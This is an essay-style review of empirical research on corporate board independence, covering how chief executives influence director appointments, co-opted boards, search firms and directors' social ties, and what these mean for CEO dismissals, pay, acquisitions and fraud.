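There is some evidence that companies choose directors who already think well of them. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2008), in *Hiring Cheerleaders*, studied stock analysts who later joined company boards, since analysts publish their opinions of companies before anyone appoints them. Of the appointed analysts' recommendations, 82.0% were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 56.9% for all other analysts. Their performance as analysts was relatively poor, so skill at spotting good companies doesn't explain the difference. After the appointments, the companies did more to manage their reported earnings and performed poorly. Few directors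 are former analysts, and some of these analysts may have been trying to win a seat. But gratitude for the seat can't fully explain their favorable opinions, which came before the appointment.

Shareholder dissent is also an imperfect measure of a director's behavior, because shareholders might oppose a director they know the chief executive proposed, whatever the director has done since. This is probably uncommon, because practitioners told Ferri and colleagues that most institutional investors don't know the disclosure rule exists. But shareholders could still notice a visible tie between the director and the chief executive.

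Selective disclosure could bias the results in either direction. Ferri and colleagues argue that companies are most willing to admit that the chief executive proposed a director when that person is well qualified and has no obvious ties, so the true differences would be larger than the measured ones. This is plausible, but a company might also disclose the chief executive's role because nobody on a deferential board finds it embarrassing. The disclosed cases would then be worse than average, and the true differences would be smaller than the measured ones.

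Shareholders are probably less happy with the directors management proposes. The records don't show whether the appointment changed those directors or whether chief executives chose personal allies in the first place.

### Search firms

Hiring a search firm looks like an easy remedy on these figures, because search firms' candidates are more experienced, less likely to have worked with anyone on the board, and more popular with shareholders.

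But a search firm has a reason to please its clients, since it may want the company's next director search and its searches for senior executives, which tend to involve the chief executive. Ferri and colleagues compare search firms to pay consultants, who want a reputation for independence but also want to be hired again. Of the search firms' candidates who had worked with someone on the board, 70% had worked with the chief executive or another executive. This group made up 18% of all the search firms' candidates, not far below the 25% among management's candidates. *Director Appointments*, by Cai, Nguyen and Walkling, reports that a senior executive at a prominent search firm said search firms keep the board's network in mind when they propose people.

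A chief executive can also give the search firm a name and let it make the recommendation. The rule requires companies to name both the firm and the chief executive in such cases, but Ferri and colleagues found only 20 directors for whom companies did so. Either chief executives rarely do this or companies rarely disclose it. Ferri and colleagues doubt that the practice is usual, because even the search firms' candidates with ties to the board had more executive and board experience than candidates from other sources. But the same difference would appear if chief executives were giving search firms the names of well-qualified friends.

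Akyol and Cohen (2013), in *Who Chooses Board Members?*, viewed search firms much less favorably. They used the same disclosure rule but studied companies' decisions instead of shareholders' votes. Companies that used search firms to find directors paid their chief executives significantly more. Those with independent directors from search firms were significantly less likely to fire the chief executive after poor performance, and they made more acquisitions, which had abnormally low returns.

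Companies choose whether to hire a search firm, so Akyol and Cohen also used geography. A company's distance from search firms affects how likely it is to use one, and if distance affects the company in no other way, it can serve as a kind of natural experiment. By this method, directors found by search firms still had a negative effect on company performance. That assumption is questionable, because search firms presumably have their offices in large business centers, where pay, competition and the supply of directors differ from those in smaller cities.

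A more basic problem is that Akyol and Cohen may have misidentified who proposed many of the directors. They assigned a source to each of 5,219 new directors at large and mid-sized US companies from 2004 to 2008. Ferri and colleagues checked 500 directors from the same group of companies in 2004 and found a specific disclosure of the source for only 40%. They believe Akyol and Cohen filled in the rest from general policy statements, such as a sentence saying that the nominating committee is responsible for recruiting. Ferri and colleagues also found many cases in which the actual source differed from the one in the policy. If they are right, Akyol and Cohen were partly comparing companies with differently worded policies.

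That is a good reason to discount Akyol and Cohen's results, but not to ignore them. Dismissals of chief executives after poor performance measure monitoring more directly than shareholder votes do, and Ferri and colleagues have no evidence on dismissals. Both papers could be right. A third of search firms' candidates have run a public company, and such people might satisfy shareholders while still sympathizing with a fellow chief executive on pay and job security. For now, a search firm's involvement is at best weak evidence that a director is independent of the chief executive.

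### Influence without a recommendation

A chief executive can shape an appointment without being the first to suggest a name. At Hewlett-Packard, a record of who first proposed each of the four new directors might not have shown Leo Apotheker's part in choosing them. Professional ties also don't guarantee protection, since the board dismissed Apotheker in September 2011, less than a year after he started.

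Cai and colleagues get around missing disclosures by using a career database to trace almost any director's connections. They studied 9,923 appointments of outside directors from 2003 to 2014. About 29% of the new directors had worked directly with someone already on the board, and another 40% had a colleague in common with a board member. These connected directors filled 69% of the seats, although the average board had such connections to only 13% of the people in the database. At S&P 500 companies, connected directors filled 90% of the seats, and the average board was connected to 21% of the people in the database.

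To check whether connected people were simply better candidates, Cai and colleagues compared each new director with people who had joined the boards of similar companies in the same metropolitan area at around the same time. These people were therefore qualified and willing to serve. A connection to the board still raised a candidate's odds of appointment by 64%.

Boards that recruit from their own networks are not necessarily captured, since connections also helped boards find people unlike themselves. Connections raised by 30% the odds that a board would add someone with a skill it lacked, and by 56% the odds that it would add someone from a different industry. Companies with complex businesses were more likely to appoint connected directors, and investors welcomed those appointments.

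Connections to the chief executive are different. Nearly 33% of new directors had one, and they were more common at companies with weak internal controls. Cai and colleagues found that appointing these directors brought lower stock returns on announcement, and that the directors received fewer shareholder votes. They also measured each new director's support relative to that of the other directors on the same ballot, which removes the effect of general discontent with the board. Ferri and colleagues' comparison does not make this adjustment.

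To look for causal evidence, Cai and colleagues used events that changed a board's network by chance. A board loses some connections when executives or directors at other companies die, and gains some when a connected company completes a merger. These events changed the typical network by less than 2%, but they predicted whether the next director would be connected. They are more useful for judging connections to the board in general than connections to the chief executive, so the chief executive might still be choosing people whom investors would have disliked anyway.

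Investors' opinions are only indirect evidence of how well directors monitor the chief executive. A better test would be whether boards full of the chief executive's candidates are slower to dismiss him or her for poor performance. Ferri and colleagues could not run that test because companies disclose who recommended a director too rarely for them to calculate what share of a board the chief executive proposed. The date each director joined is much easier to find, and it shows who was chief executive at the time.

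## Board records: directors appointed before and after the chief executive

A director counts as co-opted if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office, regardless of who proposed them. Coles and colleagues introduced this definition to test whether such directors monitor the chief executive less closely. Researchers can use joining dates to calculate the co-opted share of a board and compare it with how the board treats the chief executive.

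The data cover the S&P 1500, an index of large, mid-sized and small US companies, from 1996 to 2010. That comes to about 19,000 company-years.

### Measuring co-option

The basic measure is a share:

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office / all directors

Coles and colleagues use the share of directors who joined under the current chief executive, or "co-opted" directors, as a rough proxy for directors' reluctance to investigate in Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model. On average, 47% of a board's directors were co-opted and 69% were independent. The two shares were almost unrelated (correlation −0.07), so a board's formal independence does not indicate how co-opted it is.

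The share of independent directors stays close to 69% over a chief executive's tenure, but co-option rises because new independent directors replace the old ones. On average, independent directors who joined under the chief executive held 35% of seats. Those appointed before the chief executive took office held 34%, a share called non-co-opted independence. The total share of independent directors does not distinguish between these groups.

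Coles and colleagues also use two variants. The first gives more weight to long-serving directors, who may have more influence:

tenure-weighted co-option = years served by co-opted directors / years served by all directors

Suppose five members of a ten-person board joined after the chief executive and have served two years each, while the other five have served eight years each. Co-option is 0.5, but tenure-weighted co-option is 0.2, because the five newer directors account for 10 of the board's 50 years of service. Tenure-weighted co-option averaged 0.31 in the data.

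The second variant, residual co-option, adjusts for tenure, because co-option rises almost automatically the longer a chief executive stays. Coles and colleagues predict each board's co-option from the chief executive's tenure and subtract the prediction from the actual value. If boards typically reach 0.6 by a chief executive's eighth year, a board at 0.7 that year has a residual of 0.1. The standard deviation is 0.32 for co-option and 0.22 for the residual, which implies that tenure alone accounts for about half of the variation in co-option. Any effect of co-option is therefore hard to separate from the effects of a long tenure.

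### Dismissals

The main test is a regression of the kind used to estimate turnover-performance sensitivity:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α₀ + α₁ × (co-option × performance) + α₂ × performance + α₃ × co-option + α₄ × independence + controls

Here p is the chance that the company forces out its chief executive in a given year, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. Performance is the company's stock return over the previous year minus the market's, so −0.3 means that the company trailed the market by 30 percentage points. The controls include company size, board size, the chief executive's tenure and shareholding, and whether the chief executive chairs the board. The regression also allows for fixed differences between companies, so in effect it compares each company with itself in other years. The estimates are:

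- α₂ = −2.153, the effect of performance on a board with no co-opted directors. Better returns make dismissal less likely.
- α₁ = 2.021, the amount by which co-option weakens that effect.
- α₃ = 3.817, the relationship between co-option and dismissal when the company has exactly matched the market.
- α₄ = −0.674, the relationship between the independent share and dismissal, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

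The coefficient on performance for a given board is therefore −2.153 + 2.021 × co-option. For an average board, with co-option of 0.47, it is −1.203. If the company trails the market by 30 points, the log-odds of dismissal rise by 0.3 × 1.203 = 0.361, which multiplies the odds by 1.43. The table repeats the calculation for other boards, with the odds for an average board at a company that matched the market set to 1.

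| Co-option | Odds after matching the market | Odds after trailing by 30 points | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 91% |
| 0.47 (average) | 1.00 | 1.43 | 43% |
| 0.79 (one standard deviation higher) | 3.39 | 4.01 | 18% |
| 1 | 7.56 | 7.87 | 4% |

The main finding, in the last column, is that a bad year nearly doubles a chief executive's odds of dismissal when the board has no co-opted directors, but hardly changes them when the board is fully co-opted.

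Coles and colleagues also summarize the same regression with elasticities, which measure the proportional change in the probability of dismissal as returns change. Elasticities also depend on how likely dismissal was to begin with, so they are on a different scale from the coefficients. The elasticity shrinks by almost two-thirds, from −1.331 at average co-option to −0.476 one standard deviation higher, and is −0.092 on a fully co-opted board. When they also let the share of independent directors affect how dismissal responds to performance, that share made no detectable difference, while co-option still did.

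### Why co-opted boards appear to dismiss more chief executives

The middle columns of the table imply, oddly, that at a company that has matched the market, the odds of dismissal are about 45 times as high under a fully co-opted board as under one with no co-opted directors. By these coefficients, co-option would reduce the odds only if the company trailed the market by more than 189 points, which practically never happens. So the regression shows that departures under co-opted boards are less closely related to performance, but not that these boards fire fewer chief executives after bad years.

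Some of this may be an artifact of comparing each company with itself. Co-option starts near zero under a new chief executive and climbs until that person leaves, so chief executives tend to leave when it is highest. But Coles and colleagues got very similar results when they allowed for differences between industries instead of companies, so the artifact probably doesn't explain the whole result.

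A bigger worry is that any departure before the age of 60 counts as forced. Suppose that, in each of two groups of companies, boards dismiss 1% of chief executives after a good year and 3% after a bad one. In the first group, the chief executives are new and none leave voluntarily before 60. In the second, they have been in office for a decade, and 4% a year leave voluntarily at 57 or 58, whatever the results. The recorded rate of forced departures triples after a bad year in the first group, from 1% to 3%, but rises only from 5% to 7% in the second. The second group therefore shows more forced departures and a weaker response to performance, as in the regression, even though boards in both groups dismiss chief executives at the same rates.

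The age rule also misses dismissals. Ray Irani had run Occidental Petroleum for 20 years when large investors began demanding change in 2010, and that October the company announced that he would step down as chief executive. Irani was 75, so under the rule his departure would count as voluntary. Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, judge it a negotiated ouster. They compared their records of dismissals with those behind three published papers and found correlations of only 0.43 to 0.62 between the sets.

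These omissions are most common among long-serving chief executives, who are older and have had more time to acquire co-opted boards. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) estimates how many departures poor performance causes without labeling individual ones. It takes the departure rate at the best-performing companies as the rate that would occur anyway, and attributes any excess at other companies to worse performance. Under a widely used method of classifying departures, forced departures fall from 4.6% a year in a chief executive's second year to 1.0% from the seventeenth year on. The estimated rate of departures caused by poor performance falls much less, from 7.0% to 5.3%. Long-serving chief executives are apparently less secure than counts of forced departures suggest.

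Researchers could check Coles and colleagues' result by rerunning the regression with better records of who was fired. Gentry and colleagues read news reports and company filings to find out why each chief executive left, and made their data public. An updated version, *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021), covers the whole period Coles and colleagues studied.

The company-by-company comparison also excludes every company that never had a forced departure. This leaves only 2,152 company-years, and the excluded boards may include some of the most deferential. This limitation is less serious because the version with industry differences uses a much larger sample and gives similar results.

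### Co-option or just a long tenure?

If a chief executive's ability never changes, as the bargaining models assume, even an independent board should give less weight to each new year's results as the record grows. The main regression controls for tenure's effect on the chance of dismissal but not on the response to performance, so the estimated effect of co-option could include any such decline. However, Jenter and Lewellen found that the weight boards give to new results showed little or no decline over at least the first ten years of tenure.

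Residual co-option is the best available check, because it is uncorrelated with tenure. It still weakens the response of dismissals to performance, but the estimate falls to 1.558 and is significant only at the 10% level. The estimate is no longer significant when Coles and colleagues also let the other governance variables affect that response. The tenure-weighted version of the residual holds up better, with an estimate of 2.250. When they replaced co-option with tenure, they found a similar effect on dismissals. Tenure had no such relationship with pay or investment, so long tenure could still explain the dismissal results but not the others.

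The study also tested whether co-opted directors might be slow to act because they are inexperienced, rather than out of loyalty to the chief executive. Accounting for directors' average time on the board made little difference to the results.

### Pay and investment

Pay is easier to measure than dismissal because researchers don't have to guess why a chief executive left. Moving from a board with no co-opted directors to a fully co-opted one was associated with about 22% more pay for the chief executive. A one-standard-deviation increase in co-option was associated with 7% more, or about $345,000 a year. A higher share of independent directors was not associated with lower pay in any version of the regression.

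The extra pay doesn't appear to compensate for extra risk, since the chief executive's wealth seems to depend less on the share price when co-option is higher. A 1% change in the share price moves the chief executive's wealth by $789,000 on average, and by about $296,000 less with full co-option than with none. That difference is not quite significant at the 10% level, but there is no sign of the greater exposure to the share price that would justify higher pay. The pay result is therefore more convincing evidence of leniency than the dismissal result, although a chief executive who has become more valuable over time could still obtain both a raise and a friendlier board.

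The results for investment are weaker. Capital spending, as a share of assets, is 3% higher than average when co-option is one standard deviation higher. This relationship disappears when Coles and colleagues allow for differences between industries instead of companies. They also can't tell whether the extra spending was wasteful. Pan and colleagues, whom they cite, found that investors reacted worse to acquisitions the longer a chief executive had been in office, and linked this to the chief executive's control of the board.

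### Independent directors who joined before and after

Coles and colleagues repeated the regressions with only the independent directors among the co-opted ones, to test whether employees and gray directors who joined under the chief executive explained all of these results. The results were at least as strong. Dismissals responded less to performance, pay was higher, and the chief executive's wealth depended significantly less on the share price. Co-opted directors who were not independent were also associated with dismissals that responded less to performance, but had no significant relationship with pay.

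Coles and colleagues conclude that once a director is co-opted, formal independence makes no difference to monitoring. That conclusion is a little too strong, because they estimated the effects of formally independent and other co-opted directors in separate regressions, and the pay estimates, 0.262 and 0.130, are too imprecise to show whether the two groups differ. But the results don't support the idea that passing the formal tests protects directors from the influence of the chief executive they were appointed under.

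The results all have the opposite sign for non-co-opted independence, which is the share of the board made up of independent directors appointed before the chief executive. A larger share is associated with lower pay for the chief executive, a closer link between the chief executive's wealth and the share price, less investment, and dismissals that depend more on performance. Coles and colleagues describe these directors as the monitors who matter.

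The results for co-option and for non-co-opted independence are less separate than they appear, because the independent share of a board changes little over a chief executive's tenure. When co-opted independent directors gain seats, non-co-opted ones lose them. The estimated effects on pay are nearly equal and opposite, at 0.223 for co-option and −0.210 for non-co-opted independence. The puzzle about dismissals also remains, since boards with more non-co-opted independent directors have fewer forced departures overall.

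Most of the directors appointed before the chief executive also took part in the hiring. They might have been reluctant to admit a mistake, but the pay results suggest they were not especially generous to the person they chose. If loyalty explains the difference, directors seem to be loyal to the chief executive who appointed them rather than to one they hired.

### Using the 2002 listing rules as a test

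To separate cause from correlation, Coles and colleagues used the stock exchanges' requirement, proposed in 2002, that boards have a majority of independent directors. Companies without such a majority mostly complied by appointing new independent directors. These directors all joined under the sitting chief executive, so the rule also made the boards more co-opted. The number of co-opted independent directors at these companies doubled, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025).

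The reforms changed many other things, including the membership of pay committees and the amount of press attention on boards. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix all of these together. Coles and colleagues instead estimated the relationship between co-option and pay for four groups, and assumed that each one consists of the following parts:

| | Before 2002 | From 2002 |
|---|---|---|
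| Companies that already complied | true effect + bias | true effect + bias + reforms |
| Companies that had to add directors | true effect + bias | true effect + reforms |

"Bias" is the part of the relationship that comes from whatever normally makes co-option and pay rise together, and its size can differ between the two rows. The bottom right cell has no bias because, by assumption, the rules determined co-option at those companies. The change along the top row gives the effect of the reforms, and subtracting it from the bottom right cell leaves the true effect.

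For example, suppose going from no co-option to full co-option raises pay by 20% at compliant companies before 2002 and by 30% afterwards. The reforms then account for 10 percentage points. If the increase after 2002 is 90% at the companies that had to add directors, the true effect is 90% minus those 10 points, or 80%.

The actual results were:

| Outcome | Ordinary regression | Rule-change test |
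|---|---|---|
| Weakening of the response of dismissals to performance | 2.00 | 8.92 (significant at the 10% level) |
| Logarithm of pay | 0.23 | 0.84 (significant at the 1% level) |
| Change in wealth for a 1% change in share price, thousands of dollars | −285 | 836 (not significant) |
| Investment as a share of assets | 0.006 | 0.010 (not significant) |

The pay result still holds, and it is the best causal evidence in the paper. But the estimate of 0.84 on a logarithmic scale implies that full co-option would more than double the chief executive's pay, which is hard to believe. The ordinary regression implies an increase of about a quarter. The estimate for dismissals is more than four times the ordinary one, and so imprecise that the true effect could well be zero.

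The assumption behind the bottom right cell is also questionable. The rules forced these companies to add some directors in the first few years. After that, their boards changed for the usual reasons, including the success and long tenure of some chief executives. The test still treats all their co-option up to 2010 as if the rules had determined it. It is some evidence that co-option raises pay, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

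### What a joining date leaves out

A director who joined after the chief executive wasn't necessarily the chief executive's choice. In Ferri and colleagues' data, search firms proposed far more of the new independent directors than chief executives did. Even if many recommendations went unreported, the co-opted group must include many directors whom the chief executive merely accepted. If only the chief executive's own picks are lenient, the estimates understate the effect of being picked, because they also cover co-opted directors whom the chief executive didn't pick. But the results could also come from something all co-opted directors share, such as never having known the company under another chief executive.

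One check by Coles and colleagues provides some evidence against the view that directors are lenient because the chief executive chose them. They added Shivdasani and Yermack's measure of whether the chief executive was involved in nominations to their regressions, and the results for co-option held. On its own, the measure had no relationship with pay or with how dismissals responded to performance, even though it comes closer than a joining date to showing that the chief executive took part in the selection. The measure is crude, and the share of companies where the chief executive was involved fell from about 54% in 1998 to 1.9% in 2010, which left few cases to study after the reforms. Still, if selection by the chief executive makes directors lenient, the measure should have shown some effect.

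Joining dates can also mislead. A chief operating officer who is promoted to chief executive may have helped recruit directors years earlier, and those directors count as non-co-opted. At a company whose founder has always been chief executive, every other director counts as co-opted, whether the founder chose them all or had to accept half of them at the insistence of outside investors.

Ferri and colleagues want the SEC to require an annual table showing who recommended each sitting director. Companies currently disclose this only once, in the first filing after the appointment, so even if every company complied, investors would have to search many years of filings to learn it for a whole board. With such a table, researchers could repeat all of these tests on the directors whom chief executives actually proposed.

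### Later studies

Researchers have since linked co-option to dozens of other outcomes, including misstated accounts and corporate misconduct, mostly at US companies. Most of these researchers consider it harmful. The most useful studies examine decisions that the board itself makes and that leave a clear record.

Huang, Lim and Ng (2019), in *Not clawing the hand that feeds you*, studied clawbacks, which let a company recover pay from executives, usually after correcting its accounts. At the time, boards could choose whether to adopt them. Across 2,900 company-years from 2007 to 2013, the more co-opted a board was, the less likely it was to adopt a clawback. The relationship was stronger when a co-opted director sat on the compensation committee, and when the company had corrected its accounts before, which made a clawback more likely to cost an executive money.

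This avoids having to decide who was fired, and the pattern fits the idea that directors were protecting the chief executive. But the sample includes only companies that adopted a clawback during those years, so the study is about delay. The stakes were also low. Huang and colleagues cite an examination of 242 companies that restated their accounts after adopting clawbacks, of which only three recovered any pay. If co-opted boards hesitate over a rule that companies hardly ever enforce, they may hesitate more over one that would be enforced, though the study can't show that.

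The evidence on takeover defenses, provisions that make it difficult for an outsider to buy a company and replace its managers, is harder to interpret. Miah, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Co-opted boards and anti-takeover provisions in US firms*, studied 5,585 company-years from 2012 to 2022 and found more defenses where a larger share of the board was co-opted. According to the summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, companies with co-opted boards have 0.8% more defenses than others, but a 1% increase in the co-opted share goes with a 1.4% increase in an index of defenses. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the second implies a much larger gap between companies than the first. Other researchers have found fewer defenses at companies with co-opted boards, perhaps because a chief executive with a friendly board needs them less.

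Two other recent studies are consistent with the findings of Coles and colleagues. In *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings*, Ghafoor, Yousaf and Li (2023) found that companies hold more cash as co-option rises, which they interpret as managers serving themselves. *Co-Opted Directors and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) links co-option to weaker environmental and diversity programs, especially under powerful chief executives, and links independent directors appointed before the chief executive to stronger ones. Neither outcome measures monitoring directly, since a cautious company may have good reasons to hold cash, and shareholders disagree about how much they want spent on social programs.

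These studies also overlap, which makes their number less reassuring. Many use data on the same US companies, and many rely on the same 2002 rule change for causal evidence. If the assumptions behind that test are wrong, the causal evidence is weaker in every study that uses it.

The main evidence in favor of co-option comes from research on innovation. Nguyen, Vu and Yin (2021) studied 1,709 US companies from 1996 to 2009 in *The bright side of co-opted boards*. For a typical company, one more co-opted director was associated with 0.19 more patents a year and more citations of its patents. The result was robust only for co-opted directors who were independent. Nguyen and colleagues argue that chief executives who fear dismissal after every failure will avoid research, because it often fails, and that loyal directors reduce this fear.

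Patents are an imperfect measure of useful invention, and the effect is small. But the argument is reasonable, and Coles and colleagues found preliminary signs of something similar, though they did not report those regressions in detail. Among companies with heavy research spending or other signs that the chief executive's company-specific knowledge matters, those with more co-opted boards had higher market values relative to their assets.

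Like Coles and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues found that chief executives' dismissals and pay were less sensitive to performance where there were more co-opted independent directors, and their explanation depends on this finding. The two groups disagree about whether this harms shareholders. The answer probably depends on whether the chief executive's failures are mostly unlucky experiments or mostly bad decisions.

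## Studies of social ties between directors and chief executives

Researchers can't tell from the date a director joined the board whether the director already knew the chief executive. A director who joined last year could be a stranger found by a search firm or the chief executive's business school roommate, and either could pass every formal test of independence. Researchers therefore look for social ties in biographies, which list people's schools, past employers, clubs and charities, and then check whether boards with more ties are easier on the chief executive.

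### Shared backgrounds

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, studied the Fortune 100, the largest US companies, from 1996 to 2005. They looked for five things a director and a chief executive might have in common: university, military service, home region, academic discipline and industry. They reasoned that people meet others like themselves more often and get on with them more easily.

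By the formal tests, 87% of the boards had a majority of independent directors, but only 62% had a majority who were also free of social ties to the chief executive. In 2000, ten of the 13 directors at Cardinal Health, a healthcare company, were formally independent, but five of those ten had social ties to the chief executive, which left only five of the 13 independent on both counts. One of the directors with ties came from the same hometown, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job. Another had attended the same university and specialized in the same discipline.

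Chief executives earned about the same whether or not the board had a formally independent majority. But where the majority was also socially independent, they earned $3.3 million a year less, about a quarter of the average of $12.8 million. Where the majority was only formally independent, chief executives' pay and turnover were both less closely tied to performance.

Hwang and Kim found that chief executives with social ties to their boards were paid more, and that their companies' operating performance was worse afterwards. They argue that this is evidence against another explanation for the higher pay, which is that a company that is hard to run might need both a well-paid chief executive and a friendly board. If the extra money had been the going rate for a difficult job, there would be no obvious reason for results to deteriorate.

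The studies may not have measured friendship. Two people who grew up in Texas and studied engineering may never have met, and a director from the chief executive's industry brings expertise as well as sympathy. Social ties also became more common the longer a chief executive stayed, which suggests that chief executives choose people like themselves. But boards with many ties therefore tend to have many co-opted directors too, so some of the $3.3 million may be due to co-option rather than shared backgrounds.

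### Shared jobs, classes and clubs

Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, required stronger evidence that two people knew each other. They counted a tie between an outside director and the chief executive if the two:

- currently worked together at another company, usually as fellow directors;
- had both worked at the same other company in the past;
- had attended the same school and graduated within a year of each other;
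- were both officers or directors, and not merely members, of the same club, charity or similar organization.

Their data cover 2,083 companies in the S&P 1500 from 2000 to 2007. In a given year, about 16% of directors had at least one tie to the chief executive. The share was far higher on some boards, such as that of the bank Citi in 2001, where 56% of directors had a tie to the chief executive, Sandy Weill.

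Like Hwang and Kim, they found that formal independence alone predicted little. The number of formally independent directors had no significant relationship with a company's market value, but the number who also had no ties to the chief executive had a positive relationship with it.

Powerful chief executives seem to bring more people they know onto their boards. Fracassi and Tate measured power mainly by the number of provisions that protect a company's managers from its shareholders. Among 4,562 new outside directors, a one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with 18% more ties to the chief executive. But this measure describes the company more than the chief executive. When they used the chief executive's tenure instead, the estimate had the same sign but was not statistically significant, and it was only marginally significant for chief executives who were also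 chair and president.

The pattern also appeared among ties from clubs and charities alone. These chief executives may have known which of their acquaintances would make good directors, but that would explain the pattern only if they learned as much about people's abilities at charity meetings as by working with them.

### What happens when a friend leaves the board

To deal with endogeneity, Fracassi and Tate studied independent directors who died or left at or after the company's mandatory retirement age. Such departures usually have little to do with the company's results. Losing any experienced director might affect a company, so they compared departures of directors who had ties to the chief executive with departures of directors who had none.

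They measured value as the market value of a company's assets relative to their value in its accounts. The table shows how much this ratio changed over the five years around a departure. The changes are in logarithms, which at this size are close to percentage changes.

| | Directors with a tie | Change in value | Directors without a tie | Change in value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and retirements | 151 | +10.4% | 816 | +3.3% | 7.0 points |
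| Deaths only | 17 | +7.7% | 84 | +2.0% | 5.7 points |

Deaths are the cleaner test, because it is hard to see why directors would tend to die just before their companies improved. Retirements are more open to doubt because some directors stay past the mandatory age, and a chief executive's friends might stay through a bad period and leave once the company has recovered. Fracassi and Tate found no sign that companies recruit more friends of the chief executive in bad times, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

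The difference for deaths and retirements together is significant only at the 10% level, and the difference for deaths alone isn't significant even at that level. The size of the estimates also calls for caution, because a typical board had about nine members and it would be surprising if losing one of them regularly added 7% to a company's value. With so few events, only a large estimate could be distinguished from chance, so the true effect is probably smaller. The direction is more believable, since Fracassi and Tate got nearly the same result when they compared the companies that lost a friend of the chief executive with similar companies that lost nobody.

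They also conclude that friends on the board matter most where shareholders have few other ways to restrain managers. At companies with weak shareholder rights, value rose 9.9 points more after a friend's departure than after other departures, compared with 3.9 points more at companies with strong shareholder rights. But the difference between these figures was not statistically significant.

### Acquisitions

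Their evidence on acquisitions supports that conclusion better. The chief executive often proposes an acquisition, which the board then has to approve or refuse. Ruling on a specific request in this way is closer to a keyholder's job than dismissing a chief executive is.

Boards with more ties to their chief executives seem to have refused them less often. When the share of a company's independent directors with ties to the chief executive rose by one standard deviation, the odds that the company would bid for another company in a given year rose by 15%. The increase was 27% for ties on the executive committee, which handles major investments.

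More acquisitions would be good for shareholders if companies were otherwise too cautious, so Fracassi and Tate looked at 601 bids that were large relative to the bidder. Over three days, the bidder's share price fell by 0.81% relative to the market where ties were common and rose by 0.15% where they were rare. Nearly all of this difference came from companies with weak shareholder rights, where the figures were −1.34% and +0.23%. Ties made no significant difference at companies with strong shareholder rights.

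The average bid by a company with many ties cost its shareholders $473 million, $354 million more than at other companies. A few giant bidders must account for most of that, because a fall of 0.81% at the median company in the data would be less than $30 million.

The reforms of the early 2000s did not reduce these ties. Fracassi and Tate found that the share of board seats held by independent directors rose sharply from 2002 to 2005, while the share of those directors with ties to the chief executive stayed about the same.

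### French networks

In the United States, researchers have to guess whether two graduates of a large university know each other. Their guess is more likely to be right in France, where a few selective schools called grandes écoles train much of the business elite. Cambridge Judge Business School (2012) describes close friendships that form at these schools and continue into the boardroom.

Kramarz and Thesmar (2013) studied companies listed on the Paris Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2003. They focused on two networks, one of engineers and one of former senior civil servants. Companies where these networks were active were less likely to replace their chief executive when they underperformed.

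Nguyen (2012), in *Does the Rolodex Matter?*, also used French data and reached a similar result. Chief executives who belonged to the same networks as some of their directors were less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance. This held after Nguyen accounted for the possibility that these chief executives were abler, or that their directors knew them well enough to see that a bad year wasn't their fault.

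Nguyen also followed chief executives after their boards forced them out. Only 62% found new employment, and those with social connections were more likely to find a new and better job. Other companies may have recognized their talent, or their friends may have helped them. If friends helped, social ties make dismissal less of a punishment as well as less likely.

The French findings add to the American ones because they cover dismissals, on which Fracassi and Tate have no evidence, and because the French networks are easier to identify. It is less clear how far the French findings apply to countries where the business elite is less concentrated.

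### Old friends and new appointees

Most of the ties described so far are prior ties, which exist whether or not the chief executive had any part in the appointment. An appointment can also create a tie, because the new director may feel indebted to the chief executive. A college friend who was on the board before the chief executive arrived has only a prior tie, while a stranger whom the chief executive recruited has only an appointment tie.

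In *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015) compared the two kinds of tie at 2,736 US companies between 1996 and 2006. They found 309 frauds in which the authorities or investors named the chief executive as a respondent. They measured appointment ties by the share of directors who had joined under the current chief executive (the same measure as co-option) and by the equivalent share of the company's four other top executives. Like Coles and colleagues, they could not see who had chosen each director.

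Appointment ties were associated with more fraud and less detection, while prior ties had no significant relationship with either. Long (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)*, reports that a board made up entirely of directors appointed under the chief executive had a 19% higher incidence of fraud than a board with none, and a 14% lower likelihood that fraud would be detected. For the four executives, the figures were 20% and 12%.

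To allow for undiscovered fraud, Khanna and colleagues used a statistical model that splits the discovered cases into two parts:

chance of a discovered fraud = chance of fraud × chance of discovery if there is fraud

Suppose that 10% of companies with no directors appointed under the chief executive commit fraud, and that the authorities discover 30% of those frauds. They then discover fraud at 3.0% of these companies. If a fully co-opted board raises the rate of fraud by 19% and lowers the rate of discovery by 14%, then 11.9% of companies with such boards commit fraud, the authorities discover 25.8% of those frauds, and discovered fraud occurs at 3.07% of the companies. So 19% more fraud would produce only about 2% more discovered cases.

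A simple count would therefore miss the effect almost completely. But this also means the estimate depends heavily on how well the model separates the occurrence of fraud from its detection, which is difficult without something that affects only one of them. Some of the other results rely less on the model. Where more of the leadership had joined during the chief executive's tenure, discovered frauds had lasted longer, and the chief executive was less likely to lose the job afterwards.

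To check for reverse causation, Khanna and colleagues also used variation in appointments that came from the deaths of chief executives, other executives and directors, and from the remoteness of company headquarters. Their results held. The deaths seem more convincing than remoteness, which could itself affect how easily outsiders notice a fraud.

Khanna and colleagues suggest that people feel loyal to whoever gave them a position, and that sharing a school or former employer creates less loyalty and sometimes creates rivalry. This fits the results on co-option. If they are right, much of the problem would remain even if the chief executive's old friends were kept off the board.

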